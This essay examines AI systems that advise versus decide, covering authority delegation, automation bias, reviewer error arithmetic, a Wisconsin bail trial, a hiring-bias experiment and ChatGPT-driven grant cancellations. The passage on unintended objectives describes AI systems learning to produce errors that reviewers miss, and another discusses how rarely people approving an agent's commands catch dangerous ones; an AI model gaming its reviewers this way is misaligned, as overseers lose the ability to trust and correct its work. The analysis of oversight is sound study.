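# AI systems that advise and AI systems that decide: the risks of handing over authority in high-stakes decisions

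## What it means for an AI system to advise or to decide

Many courts, banks, hospitals, welfare offices and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work of making decisions about people. A program may estimate how likely a defendant is to skip a court date, whether a borrower will repay a loan, or which benefit claims look fraudulent. In some cases, a judge or loan officer weighs the estimate against the rest of the file and decides. In others, the estimate takes effect automatically, and nobody looks at the case unless the person affected complains.

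An *advisory system* gives its output to a person who is free to reject it before anything happens. A *deciding system* produces output that takes effect without a person approving the individual case. An organisation that turns an advisory system into a deciding one hands over *delegated authority*, the power to make decisions that bind others. There are good reasons to do this, since software is fast and cheap, and the people it replaces get tired, make mistakes and have prejudices of their own. The worry is that the person removed was the only one in a position to stop a bad decision. People in these roles often do less than their job descriptions imply, so the seriousness of that worry depends on what the person actually did.

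An AI system can advise on one part of a task and decide another. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives everyday examples, such as a system that may draft a message but not send it, or reserve a fare but not buy the ticket. Its longest example is a program that rebooks business trips. The program acts alone on domestic flights in the same cabin when the extra fare is small, and must ask a person about anything international or expensive. The company approves that rule once, and nobody then approves the individual bookings it allows, so the rule needs the scrutiny that each decision used to get. There is nothing sinister about this arrangement, since institutions have long delegated to people in the same way.

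The rebooking program is a simple *AI agent*, a system that takes a series of actions through software or equipment towards a goal someone has given it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of agents that people conflate in everyday speech: authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. The paper treats the division of authority between people and machines as a continuum. That seems right for whole systems, but for any one decision it still makes sense to ask whether a person approved it before it took effect.

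### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. In the most autonomous arrangement, no person takes part in running the system. A system is advisory only when it has a human in the loop. A system with a human on the loop decides, however closely the person watches, because its output stands unless someone acts in time.

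People ordinarily use the phrase "human in the loop" more loosely than this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and in machine learning the human may only label data or give feedback. So when we are told that a human is in the loop, we still don't know whether that person can stop anything the system does.

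People also drift from one position to another. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its programming agent. Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and let the agent run, though they also interrupt more often when something looks odd. These users moved onto the loop without anyone choosing a date for the change. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that on several plans the agent would by default proceed without step-by-step approval, with a second program screening its commands for danger.

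### Formal and real authority

The person who signs a decision may not have made it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), is the standard treatment of this gap. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right on paper to decide, from *real authority*, actual control over what gets decided.

Their model has a superior, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and proposes one. Each of them may or may not find out what the available projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she does not, she can approve his proposal, do nothing, or choose blind. Some projects are disastrous, so choosing blind is a bad bet. And as long as his interests overlap with hers to some degree, his proposal is worth more to her than nothing. So she approves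 it. Write P for the chance that the superior informs herself and A for the chance that the subordinate does. Her expected gain, before the cost of her own enquiries, is

P·B + (1 − P)·A·α·B

where B is the value to her of her own favourite project and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from his. The second term covers the decisions in which he has real authority. If he always has a proposal ready and she looks properly into one file in ten, he controls nine decisions in ten and she signs all of them.

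Given what she knows, rubber-stamping is her best choice rather than a sign of laziness, and she can regain control by learning more. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that make this harder, including having too many subordinates and having to decide urgently. An official who must clear several hundred AI recommendations a day faces both. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies *span of control*, the old management term for how many subordinates one manager can handle, to the question of how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

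Control over the options can confer authority, much as control over information can. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. A manager choosing among three AI-drafted plans, for example, cannot choose one the system left out. Park put 20 two-option business decisions to four models, including one of Meta's both before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. After that training, the Meta model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it legitimate reasons to. Such training is meant to produce some rigidity, but it also leaves part of the real authority with the vendor, whose choices the managers can neither see nor change.

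Aghion and Tirole's model also gives a reason to delegate formal authority. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so delegation increases his initiative but reduces the superior's control. This reason applies poorly to software, which does its analysis whether or not anyone overrules it. Delegating to software does save the superior's time, however, and much of the practical case for letting AI systems decide rests on that. The model also shows a limit of building AI that can only advise, which settles who holds formal authority but not who holds real authority.

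### Automation bias

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also shift real authority from a person to an AI system. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice.

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 measured how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT; about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning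 Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group's leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time and the second group's 76.1%. The trial was small, and few doctors would keep using an adviser that was wrong half the time, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary clinics. The trial is stronger evidence that wrong advice can make doctors less accurate even when they are trained to evaluate it and free to ignore it.

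Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but not by enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

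AI advice can still improve people's decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. They did better overall with AI support, even though they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion at a rate of about 7%. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court rulings against defendants who had not responded were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant, and 24% to 34% faster.

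People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) discusses that case alongside an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US military academy identified aircraft with an adviser's help. With AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds and failed to take up correct advice in about 44%. The second figure doesn't distinguish distrust of the machine from ordinary confidence in a first answer. Still, any assessment of human review has to count the damage reviewers do when they overrule a correct system.

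### Three kinds of failure, with and without a reviewer

*Bias* is systematic error that falls more heavily on some groups or kinds of case. When an AI system decides, its bias directly affects the outcomes. When it advises, a human reviewer can correct the bias if she notices it, but she may share it or simply trust the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment with a bail risk score in which people who saw the score decided no more accurately than before, and under some conditions their decisions treated racial groups more unequally. They had used the score as their starting point and so adopted the model's pattern. Each refusal of a loan may also look defensible by itself, while an excess of refusals in one neighbourhood shows only in the totals, which a person approving files one at a time never sees. Someone who has the aggregate figures may therefore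 be more useful against bias than someone who can veto individual decisions.

A *coding error* is a fault in a program, its data links or its instructions that makes the program do something its makers did not intend. For example, a benefits program might treat a missing income record as an income of zero. It would repeat the error in every such file until somebody changed the code, whereas a caseworker's mistakes would vary from file to file. The repetition gives a reviewer many chances to spot the fault, and catching it once can lead to a repair that protects everyone who comes after. But she has to check something other than the program's own output, because an income of zero on her screen gives her no reason to doubt it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects,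 because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that could have exposed the defects.

An *unintended objective* is a goal the system pursues that differs from the one people meant to give it. Suppose an agency trains its system to have as few decisions as possible reversed on review. The system may learn to decide correctly, or it may learn which wrong decisions reviewers let through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this pressure in research written by AI systems. Training on human feedback optimises the work to appear correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch. A system with no reviewer pursues the wrong goal unopposed, but a reviewed system may pursue it too, while reviewers keep approving its decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the superior keeps approving because she believes α is high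 when it is low.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system decides 100,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. If nobody reviews its output, 2,000 errors stand. If reviewers check every case and catch 60% of the errors, 800 remain. But reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturn 1% of the 98,000 correct outputs, they add 980 errors, which brings the total to 1,780. The 100,000 reviews have then reduced the number of errors by only 220. If the reviewers catch only 5% of the errors, 1,900 remain, and the same 980 mistakes bring the total to 2,880, which is 880 more than with no review.

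For the general rule, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and w the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Without review, the share of cases that end wrongly is e. With review it is e(1 − c) + w(1 − e). The second expression is smaller than e only if

c·e > w·(1 − e)

so the errors that reviewers catch must outnumber the errors they create. (This assumes yes-or-no decisions, in which overturning a wrong output produces a right one. Where many answers are possible, c should count only the errors that a reviewer actually sets right.) Because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones, even a small w does a lot of harm. With w at 1%, the catch rate that reviewers need climbs quickly as the system improves:

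| System's error rate | Errors in 100,000 cases without review | Catch rate that review must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 19% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 49% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 500 | no catch rate is enough |

The bottom of the table strongly supports handing decisions over. Once a system's error rate falls below roughly the rate at which reviewers wrongly overturn its correct decisions, reviewing every case cannot reduce the number of errors, even if the reviewers catch every mistake the system makes.

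A catch rate of 5% is not far from what Anthropic measured when it tested people approving a programming agent's commands. Hyrax reports that they stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in doing without those prompts, but the decline matches what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. With a catch rate of 13.6% and w again at 1%, approval reduces errors only if the system is wrong in about 7% of cases or more.

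A reviewer's catch rate tends to fall as errors become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. Students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells, knowing what share to expect. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Adding reviewers does not necessarily help, because a majority vote makes matters worse once the typical reviewer misses more than half of the errors. Three independent reviewers who each catch 5% of errors would catch less than 1% by majority vote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a faulty AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Reviewers' skills may also decay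 over time. In 1983, Bainbridge identified an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents.

Organisations can raise the catch rate again. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by raising the share of cancerous cells among the test images on which workers got feedback. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports higher scores among doctors who saw a reliability rating beside each AI recommendation. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

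Approval rates do not show how many errors reviewers catch, because even a careful reviewer of a good system approves nearly everything. In the example of 100,000 cases, reviewers who catch 60% of errors approve 97.8% of outputs, and those who catch 5% approve 98.9%. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts and took the high rate as a sign of habit. That may well be right, but the rate alone does not establish it. To measure how well its reviewers catch errors, an agency has to insert known errors into the queue and count how many they flag.

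### What the count leaves out

Errors differ in how much harm they do. A *false positive* means acting against someone when it was not warranted, and a *false negative* means failing to act when it was. Cutting off an entitled family's benefits and paying one ineligible claim each count as one error. If an error that slips through does k times as much harm as a wrongful overturn, the condition becomes k·c·e > w·(1 − e). The reviewers who catch 5% then do more good than harm once k exceeds 9.8, as it easily will in some decisions about liberty or life. Reviewing also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which checking every line of a financial statement takes 27 minutes and an escaped error wastes ten hours, so a full check saves time only when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

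The number of errors also does not show how they cluster. Appeals offices can absorb two thousand mistakes spread over a year and a whole country, but the same number can overwhelm them if one broken data link causes them all in one town in a single week. A single deciding system is more prone to such clusters than a few hundred caseworkers who each make different mistakes, although it is also easier to repair.

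It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, a subordinate acts without prior approval and a superior can reverse the decision later. Because reversal has its own drawbacks, the superior steps in only when the loss outweighs them, and smaller wrongs stand. A human on the loop is in the superior's position. Watching may protect people nearly as well as approving when a decision is easy to reverse, as with a held payment, but the watcher of a missile strike can no longer intervene once the system has acted. Armesto and Kolb would let a security agent cut a compromised computer off from the network but not delete its data, so that a person still decides on the irreversible step.

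Someone also has to be accountable for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be followed back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who signs hundreds of recommendations a day may be easy to find and still not meet that condition. Park describes the result as accountability separating from control, since the manager who signs remains responsible for a recommendation whose limits a vendor set. When a system decides, nobody signs each decision, so responsibility has to fall on whoever approved the rule. The law also needs a clear boundary between advice and decisions, and in a case about credit scores Europe's highest court had to say when advice that others rely on is already a decision.

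## Bail decisions in Wisconsin: judge alone, judge with a score, score alone

It is hard to tell whether human reviewers remove more errors than they add, because real institutions have no list of correct decisions to check against. A randomised trial in the criminal courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, provides better evidence than most studies. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used it to compare a judge deciding alone, a judge who sees a risk score first, and the score deciding alone. They found that showing the judge the score made little difference, and that the score alone would probably have done worse than the judge. How firmly the data support the second finding depends on how bad one thinks needless bail is.

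### The score and the trial

Shortly after an arrest in Dane County, a judicial officer holds a hearing and chooses between two main options. A *signature bond* lets the arrested person leave without paying anything, and *cash bail* requires a deposit first. The choice doesn't fully determine who stays in jail. Some people pay their bail, and others remain inside despite a signature bond because, say, the immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. (The officer's title is commissioner, but the paper says "judge".)

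The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that scientists developed with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. Its nine inputs cover the person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. The formula gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with the county's own policies and resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge may ignore the recommendation, so the PSA is an advisory system. It is also much simpler than most systems now called AI.

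In a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge and the lawyers received the PSA printout at randomly selected hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial. They could compute the PSA's recommendation even when the judge hadn't seen it, so they could measure how often the judge's decision matched it with and without the printout.

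| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Score cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Score signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Without the printout, the judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly over 30% of cases. With it, agreement rose by about 5.6 percentage points, but the judge still departed from the recommendation in almost a quarter of cases. Roughly seven in ten departures were lenient. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it, so the printout affected who faced cash bail more than how many people did.

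### The outcomes nobody can observe

Judging whether this was an improvement requires knowing which decisions were mistakes. A signature bond followed by a new arrest is a false negative, and it appears in official records. Cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond is a false positive, but it does not appear in the records because the person never got one.

The decisions under study determine which outcomes researchers can observe, which statisticians call the *selective labels* problem. Researchers can't assume that people given cash bail would have behaved like similar people without it, because judges impose it on those they consider risky, sometimes for reasons that aren't in the file.

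Randomising the advice solves part of the problem. If 1,000 hearings are randomly assigned to have the score and 1,000 to go without it, each group should contain about the same number of people who would avoid a new arrest on a signature bond. Suppose that number is 750, although nobody knows it. If the judge without the score gives signature bonds to 600 of them, the other 150 face needless cash bail. If the judge with the score gives signature bonds to 620, only 130 do. The researchers can count the 600 and the 620, since those people went free and had no new arrest. The difference of 20 would be the same if the total were 700 or 800. The trial can therefore show how much more needless bail one arrangement produces than the other, but not how much either produces.

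The method requires that the score affect defendants' behavior only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, defendants behaved differently because judges told them their scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error when the judge saw the score, overall or in any of the racial and gender groups they examined. Seeing the score also did not clearly make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject. The best rule they found for when to show the score would show it only for people with fairly high scores and the violence flag, and would reduce the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

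These data are interim, and the paper uses them to illustrate its method, but the full trial's results agree with them on this comparison. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without. It also reports no significant difference in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The score did influence decisions. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new offence, 58% got signature bonds when the judge had no score and 45% did when the judge had one.

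Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both as best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. The other is that bail itself changed few people's behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If the second explanation is right, even perfect advice could have done little for public safety there.

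### Taking the judge away

The trial had no hearings at which the score decided. Because a recommendation exists for every case, though, replacing the judge would change only the cases in which the two disagreed. Whether the change would be for the better depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Let ℓ be the *loss ratio*, the harm of one needless cash bail divided by the harm of one signature bond that ends in a new arrest. The total harm from an arrangement is then

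(false negatives) + ℓ · (false positives)

With ℓ at 1 the two errors are equally bad, and with ℓ at 2 a needless cash bail is twice as bad.

In 195 of the 943 hearings without the score, the judge granted a signature bond when the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and the researchers know what those people did next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of them were arrested again and 135 were not. If the score alone had decided, all 195 would have faced cash bail, resulting in 60 fewer false negatives and 135 more false positives than the judge's decisions.

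In another 89 hearings the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA would have recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The assumption kindest to the score is that all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, so that it spares 89 people needless bail. The change in harm from replacing the judge is then

−60 + (135 − 89)·ℓ = −60 + 46ℓ

which is an increase once ℓ exceeds about 1.3. The harshest assumption is that all 89 would have had a new arrest. The change is then −60 + 89 + 135ℓ, or 29 + 135ℓ, an increase at any value of ℓ. So above 1.3 the judge does better whatever the truth about the 89. Below 1.3 the answer depends on people whose behaviour nobody observed, and at no value is the score sure to win.

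The real analysis works the same way, but it also uses the other half of the trial to narrow the range and allows for sampling error. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried loss ratios from 0.01 to 100. With new criminal activity as the outcome, they found the judge preferable at every ratio from 1.78 up. Below that the comparison was ambiguous, and they did not find the score preferable at any ratio they tried. In their summary, they say the judge is preferable when a false positive is about as bad as a false negative or worse. That slightly overstates the result, because if the two are equally bad the ratio is 1, where the comparison was ambiguous.

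The cut-off also depends on the outcome. In the October 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues put it at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime. The second figure means the judge is preferable for anyone who thinks a new violent arrest is less than about three times as bad as a needless cash bail. Many people would say it is far worse, and for them the trial does not settle the question.

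The clearest result is that relying on the score alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail (false positives) than the judge's decisions, without a significant reduction in false negatives. The excess appeared among men and among non-white arrestees, and the overall error rate was also significantly higher for non-white arrestees. Leaving race out of a formula doesn't prevent this if the records it uses differ between groups. The trial found no such effect when a judge made the final decision, so human review seems to have kept a bias in the advice from reaching the outcomes in this case.

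Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the PSA's inputs for each person, and told it to weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of release. Llama 3 also produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge in every group, and the differences in false negatives were again mostly not significant.

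### How far the result reaches

Llama 3 is now an old model and was tested with only one prompt, so its result is weak evidence about what a current system would do. The PSA is even older and simpler. Both also had less information than the judge, who held a live hearing. The judge's advantage may have come partly from information at the hearing that the formula could not use, and a system with access to the same material might close some of the gap.

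The cut-off for recommending cash bail also matters. In the hearings without the score, the PSA would have recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25.2%. A tool that recommends bail more often will tend to produce more needless bail, even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. Dane County could have set a more lenient cut-off, but that might not have helped much, because Griffin and colleagues found that rates of missed court dates rose only modestly with the PSA's score for that risk.

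*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a sister trial in four Utah counties, where judges set bail from paper files, with no hearing. These judges were much harsher than the same PSA's recommendations. In cases where the PSA would have recommended release, they imposed cash bail about four times out of five when they didn't see the score and about seven times out of ten when they did. Letting the score decide would have meant more cash bail in Dane County and far less in Utah.

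Imai and colleagues also identify a weakness in how the Dane County analysis counts errors. It treats cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond. But some of those people would also offend under cash bail, so bail prevents nothing in their cases. The Utah paper therefore sorts defendants by what they would do under each decision. "Safe" people would not be rearrested either way, "preventable" people would be rearrested only if released, "hopeless" people would be rearrested either way, and "backlash" people would be rearrested only if the judge imposes bail. If just 5% of arrestees in Dane County were preventable, many of the cash bail decisions counted as correct probably prevented no offense.

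On this fuller accounting, whether a Utah judge with the score is preferable to one without it again depends on one's values. The worse one considers cash bail itself, the wider the range in which the judge with the score is preferable.

### The case for letting the algorithm decide

The best-known evidence for replacing judges comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on a large set of past arrests and simulated what would happen if it chose whom to jail. With the number of people in jail held constant, crime fell by up to 24.7%. With crime held constant, the program could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. ("Crime" in these figures includes failing to appear in court, the main outcome in the New York data.)

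The researchers too had to deal with selective labels, and did so by using differences in leniency between judges. A lenient judge releases many people, and the later behaviour of those people is on record. The researchers had the program choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, then compared the crime committed by the people left free under each. This works if strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, which is plausible where cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance.

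The New York and Dane County results can be reconciled because the studies tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a more flexible program, built on far more data, and compared it with judges at equal jailing rates. The Dane County study tested a nine-input formula at the cut-off the county had chosen. The New York study is therefore a better guide to what a good algorithm could achieve, and the Dane County study to how a tool that courts actually use performs. The New York result comes from a simulation, and no court ran the program.

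Judges also differ in how well they override a bail algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Dane County's commissioners may resemble that 10%, and a county considering removing its judges from the decision would want to know which group its own judges belong to.

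Outside the courts, the broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating content.

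The meta-analysis also found that when people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two tended to improve on both. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse. This is a serious argument for letting AI systems decide, because it suggests that human review reduces accuracy when the AI is more accurate than people. It also fits the arithmetic of reviewers who overturn correct outputs. However, the experiments mostly predate today's models, and an average across many tasks doesn't establish what will happen in a particular one. In Dane County, the judge seems to have been more accurate than the score, but adding the score still brought no detectable gain.

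Advice can work much better than it did in Dane County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a risk score for child-protection supervisors in Northampton County, who decide which reports of maltreatment need closer scrutiny. The randomised study covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence of wider racial disparities. One plausible reason for the better result is that the supervisors' decisions could change what happened to the children, whereas bail seems to have changed the behaviour of few defendants.

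### When the advice is biased

The Dane County judge rejected much of the score's advice, whereas people in a hiring experiment rejected very little of the advice they were given, even when it favoured one race. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited participants online to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. The final data cover 528 people and 1,526 rounds of screening.

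In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, with work histories that other people had rated as similarly good. Two of these four were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth résumé was for a different line of work, to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

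The recommendations were simulated, so the researchers could set how biased they were. "Moderate" bias matched the racial preferences that the researchers measured in three real language models, or reversed them. "Severe" bias recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The results for high-status jobs were:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance of a participant picking mostly white candidates |
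|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favouring white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favouring non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favouring non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants favoured neither white nor non-white candidates. With moderately biased advice, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations, so they removed essentially none of the bias. They resisted severe bias a little. Distrusting the system did not help much. Among people who called the recommendations poor, severe bias towards non-white candidates still cut the chance of a mostly white selection by 44.6 percentage points.

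The study's design made the advice easy to follow, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and a participant gave up nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. The participants were mostly not professional recruiters, they earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and nobody would hold them responsible for a bad hire. The researchers also discarded about 15% of the original rounds because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some were not reading closely. A recruiter who knows the job and will work with the person hired might resist the advice more. But real shortlists often contain several candidates of similar quality, and recruiters are often in a hurry, so the setting is plausible.

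Wilson and colleagues tested one remedy by having some participants first take an implicit association test, a sorting task meant to reveal unconscious links between race and status. These participants seemed around 13% more willing to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

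The same paper cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The experiment gives little reason to expect that reviewers at the other companies would notice a moderate bias. As with refused loans, the bias is more likely to show up in a comparison of selection rates across many vacancies, with and without the recommendations.

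## The cancelled humanities grants: ChatGPT's answers and an official's signature

Participants in the hiring experiment rarely resisted biased advice, but Michael McDonald objected to some of the reasons an AI gave for cancelling grants. In April 2025 he was acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and similar fields. Two officials from outside the agency wanted to cancel most of its existing grants, and McDonald told them that some of their stated reasons did not justify cancellation. He didn't know ChatGPT had written those reasons. The officials cancelled the grants anyway and put his name on the cancellation letters.

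The cancellations ended more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She decided the case without a trial, from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, and her opinion shows in unusual detail how a chatbot's answers became government decisions.

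### From staff ratings to a cancellation list

NEH normally awards grants slowly. Outside experts review each proposal, the agency's staff make recommendations, and a council of private citizens advises the chairperson, who decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs follow the council's advice more than 90% of the time because they trust the expert review. So even in ordinary years the chair's signature was largely a formality, but it rested on reviews by people who knew the field. Cancellations were very rare. Wolfson could recall only a couple in roughly two decades, involving grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

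In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and what he called gender ideology, as far as the law allowed. In February he ordered them to review their grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House body meant to cut spending.

NEH's staff first reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to the president's themes as high, medium, low or not applicable. The ratings alone did not end any grants.

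Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, the two DOGE officials, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had any experience with government or grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and had built a spreadsheet with categories called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted these labels were subjective. The day after the meeting, Wolfson sent the two men the staff's ratings.

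The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that sued, has published a list of the evidence. According to ACLS, Fox marked all the grants that staff had flagged as involving DEI. For grants that staff had rated "not applicable", he used ChatGPT. He submitted 1,162 descriptions in all, copied from the agency's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not read the grant applications or look at the projects' websites.

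Fox put ChatGPT's answers into a new spreadsheet, with one column for yes or no and another headed "DEI Rationale". He combined these with the staff's ratings and gave the lists to McDonald. The final lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

### A question that almost any grant could fail

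Each prompt opened with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox told ChatGPT to start with "Yes" or "No" and then explain the answer, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

One of the grants was for a whaling museum that wanted to build an exhibit around a full-size whale skeleton. Its description promised visitors an experience that was "inclusive," among several other adjectives. ChatGPT answered that an inclusive experience was in line with DEI principles. The museum presumably meant that the exhibit would suit all its visitors, but ChatGPT had no definition of DEI to go by and linked the grant to DEI because of that one word.

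The Boston Symphony Orchestra had a grant to rescue deteriorating tapes of Boston Pops concerts broadcast between 1958 and 1979. ChatGPT answered "Yes" on the grounds that preserving the recordings promoted DEI "by sharing valuable cultural heritage". Nearly everything a humanities agency pays for does that. The words "relate at all" require only a faint connection, which can always be found between culture and diversity.

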